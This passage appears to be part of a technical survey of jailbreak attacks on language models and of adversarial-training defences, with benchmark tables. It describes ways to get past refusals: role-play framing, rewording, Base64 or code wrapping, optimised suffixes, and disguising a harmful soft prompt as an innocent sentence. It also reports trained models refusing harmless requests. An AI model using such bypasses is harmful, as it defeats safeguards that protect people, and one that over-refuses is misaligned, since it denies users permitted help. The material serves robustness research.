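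### Access, cost and readability

| Attack | Access | Cost of one attack | Readable? | Use on other models | What a success teaches a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Text interface | A person's time | Yes | Paste it in | A scenario or format that safety training missed |
| PAIR | Text interface | About 34 seconds and $0.03 | Yes | Paste it in | The same, and which strategy worked |
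| GCG | White-box | About 1.8 hours on a GPU | Rarely | Paste it in | Some odd string of real tokens prevents a refusal |
| AutoDAN | White-box | Many rounds of rewriting and scoring | Yes | Paste it in | Variations on a known jailbreak still work |
| Soft prompt | White-box | 1 to 2 seconds on small models | No | The vectors fit one embedding space | Some input vectors prevent a refusal, perhaps none that match text |

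The computing requirements for PAIR and GCG come from attacks on Vicuna by Chao and colleagues, and the soft-prompt figure comes from Schwinn and colleagues. The comparison is only rough because the hardware differed. PAIR also looks less demanding than it is, because it can run both language models on someone else's servers over the internet.

Readability matters because a provider can filter out text that looks unnatural. Li, Wang and Mao measured perplexity with GPT-2 and obtained averages of about 3,250 for successful GCG suffixes against Llama 2 and 105 for AutoDAN prompts. When Chao and colleagues blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than the plain requests in their benchmark, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. They had generated both sets of prompts without the filter, so an attack designed to evade it might do better. Such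 a filter cannot check a soft prompt, because a soft prompt contains no text.

### What a success teaches a developer

PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88 of 100 requests using all three strategies, and on 82 using role-play alone. A successful role-play prompt shows that the model's refusals don't generalise to other requests with the same meaning. For example, the model refuses to give a pancake recipe but writes one as dialogue for a fictional chef, although the dialogue gives the reader the same recipe.

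Small changes in wording can also get past a refusal. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial" was often enough. They got past a refusal from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that substituted other words for the key terms. Encoding a request in Base64 or hiding it in computer code exploits a similar weakness, since the model can recover the meaning but may have been trained on few refusals in that format.

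A developer can act on this kind of result directly, by adding role-play requests and encoded requests to the safety training and then testing with new ones. Old jailbreaks make a poor test because developers can train on them or filter them out. Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most successful templates from a public collection, which worked on an average of 56% of requests to Vicuna, but only 3% to GPT-4 and none to Llama 2. Llama 2 might still comply with new prompts that a person wrote for it.

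GCG suffixes are harder to learn from. Some contain a recognisable fragment, such as a garbled request to start with an affirmative word, but many have no obvious meaning. A soft prompt is even harder to interpret. It shows that the model's refusals are sensitive to inputs no user can type, but not what kind of request was missing from the training data. The developer can still compare how much optimisation different models withstand, or train the model against the vectors. Whether such training also protects against role-play would need to be tested separately.

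### The discretisation gap

An evaluator who has trained a soft prompt may want a text version to try on a deployed system. The obvious method is to replace each learned vector $p_i$ with the token whose embedding is nearest:

$$\text{token}(p_i) = \arg\min_{v} \lVert p_i - E_v \rVert_2$$

Suppose "soup" has the embedding $(1, 0)$, "stew" has $(0, 1)$, and the learned vector is $(0.6, 0.5)$. The learned vector is 0.64 from "soup" and 0.78 from "stew", so the method replaces it with the embedding of "soup". Training does not ensure that this embedding also works, and the resulting loss of effect is called the discretisation gap.

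Zou and colleagues found it "relatively trivial" to build attacks from soft prompts, but had little success with PEZ, a method meant to keep learned vectors convertible to text. Throughout training, PEZ computes gradients at the real tokens nearest to the vectors, and it converts the final vectors to tokens at the end. It made Vicuna comply with 11 of 100 requests and Llama 2 with none. GCG, which works with real tokens from the start, made Vicuna comply with 99 and Llama 2 with 56.

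Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient*, narrow the gap in a different way. At each position in the suffix, they learn a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, which sum to one, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Each update multiplies the weights $x$ by a factor that depends on the gradient:

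$$x \leftarrow \frac{x \odot e^{-\eta \nabla F(x)}}{z}$$

Here $F$ is the loss, $\eta$ sets the step size, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $z$ rescales the weights to sum to one. If "soup" and "stew" start at 0.5 each, with gradients of 2 and −2 and $\eta = 0.1$, the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. Extra terms in the loss push each position towards a single token, so that choosing the token with the largest weight at the end changes the input less. (The experiments used a variant of this update with momentum.)

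Even readable nearest tokens may reveal nothing about what a soft prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 while keeping them close to a text of the researchers' choice. They minimised

$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E_{\text{text}} \rVert_2^2}{L}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the task, $E_{\text{text}}$ holds the embeddings of the chosen text, $L$ is its length in tokens and $\gamma$ sets how much closeness matters. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. For sorting film reviews into positive and negative, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9% on average, while the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. One soft prompt that rated film reviews decoded exactly to a line of computer code. Soft prompts close to a correct description of the task worked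 no better than those close to unrelated text.

A soft prompt can perform one task while its nearest tokens spell out an unrelated text, because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token and a deep network can respond very differently to each of them. The effect was stronger in larger models. Making the prompt decode to an unrelated text caused a relative loss of accuracy on film reviews of 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. Khashabi and colleagues designed their soft prompts to mislead, so ordinary ones won't necessarily decode to a sensible but irrelevant text. Still, an evaluator can't treat the nearest tokens as an explanation of what a soft prompt does, and a developer could pass off a harmful soft prompt as the innocent sentence it decodes to.

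*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, from April 2026, also found that changes to the input embeddings of safety-trained models can turn a harmful reply into a safe one without showing up in the decoded text. Its defence adjusts the embeddings of a user's request until a moderation service gives the reply a low harm score. On 2,000 adversarial requests, the number of flagged replies fell from 218 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17 to 0 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, but only from 278 to 59 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. In every case the adjusted embeddings still decoded to the user's original words, partly because the method takes small steps and keeps the embeddings pointing in nearly their original direction.

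The researchers also ran the method in reverse, to increase harm, and got no meaningfully harmful replies. They suggest that safety training surrounds ordinary requests with a broad region in which the model refuses. The failure is weak evidence for this because their method estimates the gradient from how the harm score changes under random shifts, and the score hardly changes while a model keeps refusing. Li and colleagues computed exact gradients towards a compliant opening and obtained harmful replies to 72–79% of AdvBench requests, using shifts that also left the nearest tokens unchanged. They mostly used smaller and older models, but their result shows that such a region can contain many inputs that produce harmful replies and that a weak search misses.

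### Turning learned vectors into words

LARGO uses the target model to turn a soft prompt into text. It first trains a soft prompt of 200 vectors, placed after the request. It then presents these vectors to the model as a user's message and asks the model to summarize it. LARGO appends the summary to the original request as a text suffix. If the model still refuses, LARGO converts the summary back into embeddings, resumes training from there and repeats the process, for up to 15 rounds. Successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average, or a little under three minutes.

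The table gives success rates in per cent on 200 AdvBench requests. A reply counted as a success if it contained keywords from the request and no refusal phrase.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Phi-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39.0 | 20.0 | 54.5 |
| AutoDAN | 18.0 | 7.0 | 76.0 |
| LARGO | 42.0 | 51.0 | 79.0 |
| Summaries of random vectors | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

With StrongREJECT as the judge, the rates on the smaller Llama 2 were 28.0% for LARGO, 25.5% for GCG and 12.0% for AutoDAN. LARGO's lead over GCG is five requests out of 200, which could easily be chance.

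Li, Wang and Mao included the random vectors to test whether any irrelevant paragraph would confuse the model into complying. The low success rates suggest that it would not, but LARGO could try up to 15 different paragraphs on each request, and the paper doesn't mention repeated tries for the random vectors. If each random paragraph had an independent 2% chance of success on every request, at least one of 15 would succeed on about 26% of requests.

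LARGO's suffixes are fluent, but they don't explain the attack. They read like ordinary passages about delivery times or office software, with no visible connection to the request. They also may not mean the same thing to the model as the vectors did, since LARGO keeps whichever summary works. Li, Wang and Mao don't report a success rate from before conversion, so readers can't tell how much of the vectors' effect survives.

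### Transfer between models

A text jailbreak found on one model can be tried on any other, though it may not work there. The best-known example is the set of suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models. The best of three short suffixes worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. Joining the three into one long suffix raised the rate to 79.6%, and counting a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked raised it to 86.6%. By that last measure, the rate was 46.9% for GPT-4, 47.9% for an early Claude model and 2.1% for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that transfer to GPT-3.5 was unusually easy because Vicuna, one of the models they optimised on, was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Transfer also declined when the search ran for too long, a sign that the suffixes were overfitting to the source models.

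Prompts with a readable meaning seem to transfer better between models. Chao and colleagues took prompts found on Vicuna and tried them on other models. PAIR's prompts succeeded 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini, compared with 4% on each for GCG's. On GPT-3.5, GCG's prompts did better, at 57% compared with 52% for PAIR's. Neither method's prompts worked on more than 1% of requests to Llama 2. LARGO's suffixes transferred better than GCG's in eight of nine pairings, but even between the two sizes of Llama 2 the best rate was 31%.

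Transfer rates also need a baseline that shows how often the target model complies without the attack. Suffixes that Biswas and colleagues optimised on Llama 2 succeeded on 20.5% of requests to Llama 2 itself but on 47.0% of those to Mistral. Mistral probably answered many of these requests because it refuses less in general, rather than because the suffixes transferred well. The same researchers had limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

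A soft prompt trained on one model usually can't be used on another. A vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model whose embeddings have 5,120, and even in two models of equal width, the same numbers may represent entirely different things. This also prevents an attacker from training one soft prompt against several models, whereas GCG can search for one suffix against several. GCG's gradients have one entry per vocabulary token, so when models share a tokenizer, the search can add up each token's entries across models. Embedding gradients have no such common coordinates, though two fine-tuned versions of the same base model may be an exception if their embeddings have barely changed.

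Evaluators can still check whether separately trained attacks succeed on the same requests across models. Li and colleagues did this with attacks that shift the request's embeddings. On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded on all four models for 21% of requests and on none for 36%. If results were independent across models, the same average success rate would have given about 4% and 9%. Some requests therefore seem hard for every model, either because safety training covers them well or because small models can't produce a reply that a judge would call harmful.

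### Head-to-head results

Reported success rates for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 vary widely, even with one suffix per request. The rate is 56% in the original paper by Zou and colleagues, 39% in *LARGO*, 37.5% in tests by Li and colleagues, 13.5% in tests by Biswas and colleagues and 2% in tests by Chao and colleagues. The requests, judges and settings all differ, so comparing a soft-prompt rate from one paper with a GCG rate from another is nearly meaningless. Only tests that run both attacks under the same judges are informative.

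Biswas and colleagues ran such a test in August 2025, using 50 requests from each of four benchmarks. A reply counted as harmful only if two automated judges both flagged it. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Model | Soft prompt, converted to tokens | GCG | Weights over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| Vicuna | 19.0 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| Mistral | 30.0 | 49.5 | 60.0 |
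| Falcon | 19.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| MPT | 20.5 | 43.0 | 45.5 |

The soft prompt came last on every model, even counting a fourth method that the table omits. But the researchers had replaced each of its vectors with the nearest token before testing it, so the result doesn't show how well the original vectors worked. The step size was 0.1, a hundred times what Schwinn and colleagues used in their safety experiments. The larger steps probably carried the vectors further from any token and made the conversion worse.

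Li and colleagues left the vectors unchanged. Their April 2026 test also required two judges to agree. It included nanoGCG, a version of GCG that attacks one request at a time, and BEAST, which builds a suffix by beam search without using gradients to choose tokens. Each table cell gives the success rate in per cent on AdvBench, then on HarmBench.

| Model | Soft prompt | nanoGCG | BEAST | Shifts to the request |
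|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 46.2 / 33.4 | 29.0 / 21.9 | 24.6 / 43.8 | 78.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.2 / 39.4 | 37.5 / 26.3 | 5.6 / 8.1 | 71.7 / 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3 / 24.1 | 8.5 / 6.9 | 4.6 / 12.5 | 72.7 / 37.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 / 16.9 | 23.5 / 19.4 | 15.2 / 16.9 | 75.6 / 50.0 |

On both benchmarks, the soft prompt beat nanoGCG on three of the four models but lost to it on Llama-3.2-3B. That loss is slightly larger than sampling error would usually explain on AdvBench, but not on HarmBench. The soft prompt also lost to BEAST by ten points on Vicuna with HarmBench.

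A soft prompt can match any text suffix of the same length, so when a token search does better, either the soft prompt's training missed inputs that the search found, or the soft prompt had too few vectors to match them. Similarly, PAIR did better than the original embedding attack against circuit breakers on Mistral until other researchers improved the embedding attack's optimiser. On Llama-3.2-3B, the training objective may explain the weaker result. With the soft prompt, 82.7% of replies to AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrases, compared with 48.5% for nanoGCG, but fewer of the replies were harmful. The soft prompt often prevented a refusal without getting a useful answer. Real tokens may disturb the rest of the reply less because the model has processed them before.

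Neither test gave the attacks the same amount of computation. Biswas and colleagues ran every method for the same number of steps, but each GCG step tested 512 candidate suffixes, while a soft-prompt step needs only one forward and one backward pass. Li and colleagues allowed their own attack up to four runs of 100 steps and don't state how many steps the other three attacks received. *LARGO* also gave the attacks the same number of iterations, although each iteration of its attack includes a whole training run.

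A fairer comparison would give both methods the same total compute and the same number of judged replies. The 256,000 forward passes in a full GCG search use as much compute as about 85,000 soft-prompt steps, if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one. That is enough for more than 400 restarts of 200 steps each. An evaluator who already has a working text suffix can also start the soft prompt from its embeddings and save a copy before training. If the trained vectors then do worse than the text on a separate set of requests, the training is at fault, and the evaluator can return to the saved copy.

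## Predicting and improving robustness to text attacks

Users of a closed model can attack it only with text, so a soft-prompt test is most useful to the model's developer if resistance to soft prompts tends to come with resistance to text attacks. Some researchers check whether models that resist continuous attacks also resist text jailbreaks. Others train models against continuous attacks and then try to jailbreak them with text.

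### Predicting text attacks from other attacks

Che and colleagues divide attacks into input-space attacks, which change only the text, and model tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal vectors. Embedding attacks count as tampering even though they don't change the weights. The study used five input-space attacks: GCG, an older token search called AutoPrompt, BEAST, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. Of the six tampering attacks, one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed a hidden layer, one deleted the least important weights (pruning), and three fine-tuned the model, one of them using only harmless text.

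They ran all 11 attacks on 65 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each trained to forget hazardous biology. They measured an attack's success by how many points it added to a model's score on multiple-choice biology questions. On models where the embedding attack added more points, the text attacks tended to add more too. The same was true of the hidden-layer attack, pruning and harmless fine-tuning. Correlations between text attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, and those between tampering and text attacks were generally weaker.

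Tampering attacks still added some information. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the best text attack would do on each model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering attacks. The set of three attacks with the smallest prediction error was BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack. Tampering attacks did not improve predictions of how well text attacks did on average.

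There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these correlations. Most of the 65 models are successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they are far from independent, and Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. They also tried a proprietary text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. Correlations with this attack's success were weaker, and only those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained clear.

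There is even less evidence on refusals. In a parallel experiment on nine versions of Llama 3, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of the five text attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The success of tampering attacks did correlate with that of Cascade, a proprietary attack carried out over several turns of conversation.

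### What a conservative estimate means

Che and colleagues want language models to have a safety margin, as buildings do when engineers design them to withstand heavier loads than they expect. A tampering attack gives a conservative estimate of a model's robustness to text attacks if it does at least as well as the best text attack on that model. For example, if fine-tuning adds 20 points to a model's biology score, the evaluator would expect no text attack to add more than that.

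The better of two fine-tuning attacks met this standard on 64 of 65 models when compared with the five text attacks, and on 60 of 65 with the proprietary one. In the refusal experiment, it did not meet it on one of nine models, which its developer had trained to comply with everything. Cascade often did better than the tampering attacks. The estimate therefore describes past results, and a new text attack can exceed it.

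The estimate can also be very loose. One model, trained with circuit breaking to forget biology, answered 26% of the questions correctly. The best text attack raised this to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%. A developer who planned for a 40-point gain would have been safe, but would have learned little about the two-point gain from text. On the original Llama 3, which had not been trained to forget anything, the best text attack did better than the best tampering attack, with 75% against 71%.

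These figures concern fine-tuning. They don't justify treating the success rate of a soft prompt as a ceiling on what text can do.

### Continuous adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model practise on attacks while it learns. For each training example, an inner loop searches for the most damaging change to the input, and an outer loop adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change:

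$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct output and $T(x)$ the set of permitted changes. An earlier method for language models, R2D2, used GCG in the inner loop, which made training very slow. Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training algorithm, CAT, replaces GCG with gradient steps on the request's embeddings.

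The inner attack in CAT looks for a shift $\delta$ that makes a particular harmful reply $\hat{y}$ more likely. It takes ten steps and keeps each embedding within a small distance of its starting point. The outer loop then minimises three terms:

$$-\underbrace{\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward safe}} + \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from harmful}} - \underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

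The safe reply $y$ is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The pair $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary request with its answer. Suppose that under attack the pancake model gives the refusal probability 0.10 and the recipe 0.40. The toward term is then $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$ and the away term is $\ln 0.40 = -0.92$. If training changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.01, the terms become 0.22 and −4.61.

The away term can fall indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that this term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it fell too far. They therefore almost switch off the toward and away terms once each passes a cut-off, and use seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. A second algorithm, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples because its loss compares the new model's probabilities with the original's,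 which discourages large changes.

One GCG attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, while one embedding attack takes 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 165.6 million passes and CAPO needs 552,960, which is the paper's headline 299-fold reduction. CAT needs 234,000, a reduction of about 708-fold. Part of the reduction comes from shorter training and smaller batches, since the change of attack alone reduces passes only 128.5-fold.

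### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered, all in per cent.

| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
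| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

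(The paper's table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and training settings indicate CAT. The text also puts PAIR's success against R2D2 at 40%, not 60%.)

GCG and AutoDAN became much less successful on every model after CAT or CAPO training, although neither training method used these attacks. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 87.5% to 17.5% is far too large to be chance.

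A control experiment links the improvement to the embedding attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but without the attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on one model and rose by 2.5 on the other. When they trained Gemma with one attack step per example instead of ten, the success rate fell by 62.5 points.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a correlation that high with a p-value of only 0.0075 suggests just four data points, and all the models are variants of Gemma 2B.

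Robustness seems to carry over least to PAIR. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 and barely changed it on Mistral. *MixAT* (2025) reports a similar result on Llama 3 8B, where CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but PAIR's went from 67.5% to 70%. A likely reason is that CAT trains on small shifts around the original wording, which GCG keeps but PAIR rewrites.

*MixAT* therefore trains on rewritten requests and applies the embedding attack on top of them. It counts a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds, including sending the request unchanged. By this measure, attacks broke 100% of requests on the original Zephyr, 70% with the published CAT version and 15% with MixAT. Training on rewritten requests alone left the rate at 77.5%, mostly because GCG and handwritten jailbreaks still worked. Text and embedding attacks seem to cover different weaknesses.

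### Over-refusal and the chat template

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on all these tests. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore the main side effect to check for, and the usual benchmarks can miss it.

Safety tests usually include the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. Standard tests of usefulness, such as the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, usually leave it out. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this difference is unrealistic, because a deployed system doesn't switch the template on and off depending on the question.

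Without the template, the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly more than the original Zephyr's 60.3%, so the training appeared not to have harmed its performance. With the template, it answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story", for example, apparently because blunt commands resembled the harmful examples in its training data. When the researchers put 5,700 MMLU questions in the template, this model refused 308. Their own Zephyr model refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests, so a test of that size can also miss unnecessary refusals.

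Models refuse more often when a request sounds dangerous. *MixAT* reports scores on XSTest, where a lower score means more refusals of harmless requests. CAT lowered Llama 3's score from 98.0 to 48.4, and the paper's own method lowered it to 40.0. On Zephyr, the paper's method scored 74.0, compared with 50.8 for the published CAT version.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) improved CAT in another way and found the same trade-off. Ordinary training averages the loss over all attacked examples, so a few examples on which the model keeps failing hardly affect it. Their method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to $e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}$, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its loss and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. With losses of 1 and 3 and $\tau = 1$, the harder example gets 88% of the weight.

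On Mistral, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks on a CAPO-trained model from 44.1% to 20.6%. The average covers direct requests, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, the attack that CAT had most trouble with. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests. With another version, built on *MixAT*, the attacks succeeded 1.25% of the time on average, and the model kept more of its usefulness.

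### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the inner attack from the embeddings to the hidden layers. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a request into activations and $g$ the part that turns those activations into a reply. In the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, the attacker picks a bounded shift that makes a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ likely, and training then makes a harmless reply $y$ likely under the same shift:

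$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}), \qquad \min_\theta \mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y)$$

Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training of Llama 3 8B with refusal training under both embedding and latent attacks. The table shows success rates in per cent, and the rates for the trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Version | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilled reply | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many examples plus GCG |
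|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR, which became more successful until the researchers added the continuous attacks to training. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden-layer attacks, because the last version also used embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

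On Llama 2, the combined training took nine times as much compute as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. The combined training therefore used over 700 times less compute than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that the inner attack accounts for about two-thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training. They reduced the compute per step by 29.6% on average, with some loss of robustness, by running the attack on a pruned copy of the model and training far fewer parameters. They tested this on classifiers, so the result may not hold for models that write replies.

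### Why training on embeddings might help against text

The shifted vectors in continuous adversarial training don't match any real text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, April 2026) gave the first theoretical explanation.

They analyse a much simpler system, a transformer with a single linear attention layer. Its prompt is a list of $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, and its task is to predict the answer to one more. An embedding matrix $W$ converts each example into a vector. During training, an attacker may move each of these vectors by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ examples before they are embedded, by up to $\rho$ each, as a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove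 that the expected error under this second attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly $W$ stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Because $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, training against larger shifts in the embeddings lowers the limit on the error from attacks on the input.

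With two singular values of 1, for example, the fraction $\sum_i \sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4)$ is 2 when $\epsilon = 0$, 1 when $\epsilon = 1$ and 0.12 when $\epsilon = 2$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the value in Fu and Wang's experiments, it is still 2.00. A small radius matters in this formula only if some singular values are also small. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and reducing that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The formula is a plausible account of why the carry-over can happen, but for a system far simpler than a chatbot.

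Fu and Wang also ran CAT on six models with two to eight billion weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6% and PAIR's from 46.2% to 15.2%, a much larger fall for PAIR than the earlier studies found on Phi-3, Mistral or Llama 3. But some models became much less useful. On Mistral, PAIR's success rate fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, but the model's ordinary answers beat a reference model's in only 16% of comparisons, down from 91%. The model may resist jailbreaks partly because it has become so bad at answering. All the experiments used the same radius, so they don't test whether a larger one helps.

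The theory suggests that an embedding matrix should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. On Vicuna, the win rate rose from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 46% to 30%. The new version also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from plain CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the penalty.

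### Training without a harmful target

Chen, Wang and colleagues argued in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) that earlier latent attacks are too uniform. An attack that always aims at a fixed harmful reply mostly teaches a model to resist direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and replies in other languages.

Their inner attack learns 64 directions without using a target reply, and adds each in turn to the activations at layer 10. For each direction, it measures the average change at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. These 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attack maximises the nuclear norm $\lVert C \rVert_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This rewards changes that are large and different from one another. For example, two identical changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular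 changes of length 1 have a norm of 2. The outer loop then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

Chen and colleagues compared this with four other methods. One is Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted latent adversarial training. ReFAT removes the model's refusal direction during training, and Deep-Refusal does so at randomly chosen layers and positions. DAT trains on a wider range of generated prompts. Chen and colleagues tested all the models with seven text attacks and report StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the average score over the seven attacks, followed by the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from OR-Bench that the model refused.

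| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 / 5.6 | 15.7 / 10.0 | 50.8 / 1.2 |
| Targeted latent | 10.2 / 21.5 | 6.6 / 38.4 | 12.7 / 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 16.7 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 12.1 / 3.6 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 / 18.1 | 6.7 / 32.3 | 11.9 / 3.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 / 15.4 | 6.3 / 27.4 | 10.9 / 3.3 |
| Target-free | 4.1 / 12.5 | 4.2 / 19.5 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

The target-free method has the lowest attack scores on all three models. Much of its lead comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in computer code. On Qwen, the other methods lowered that attack's score only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the target-free method lowered it to 6.3. Its advantage is smaller against TAP, which, like PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request. TAP's score on Qwen was 11.6 with the target-free method and 12.7 with DAT.

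Every method increased over-refusal on every model. On Llama 3, the target-free method nearly doubled it, from 10.0% to 19.5%, and targeted latent training nearly quadrupled it. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their trained Llama 3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Both the training runs and the requests differed between the two tests. Their harmless requests resembled the harmful ones in style, whereas those in OR-Bench are close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. The target-free models had also trained on 1,000 other requests from OR-Bench, so their over-refusal on a different benchmark could be higher.

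Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the directions. In an experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. A control with 64 similar directions would have been useful, because the benefit could come from the number of directions rather than their variety.

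### Small shifts and unlimited soft prompts

Unlimited embedding attacks have broken every model in several studies, including models with special defences. Training on embedding attacks can still make models more robust to attacks of limited size. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their own models with both kinds of attack. The trained models resisted attacks within the radius used in training better than the original models did, but an unlimited attack drove the loss to zero on all of them.

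Both results make sense if training moves successful inputs further away without removing them. Suppose the smallest shift that gets a pancake recipe out of a model is 0.04 long before training and 0.30 afterwards. An attack limited to shifts of 0.05 succeeds before training and fails after it, while an attack without a limit succeeds both times.

Text attacks can move an embedding much further than 0.05, but only to the embedding of another real token, and a search can test only a few of the possible token combinations. If training leaves fewer combinations that work, GCG will fail more often, even though a soft prompt can still reach vectors that work. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because none of these studies counts the remaining combinations.

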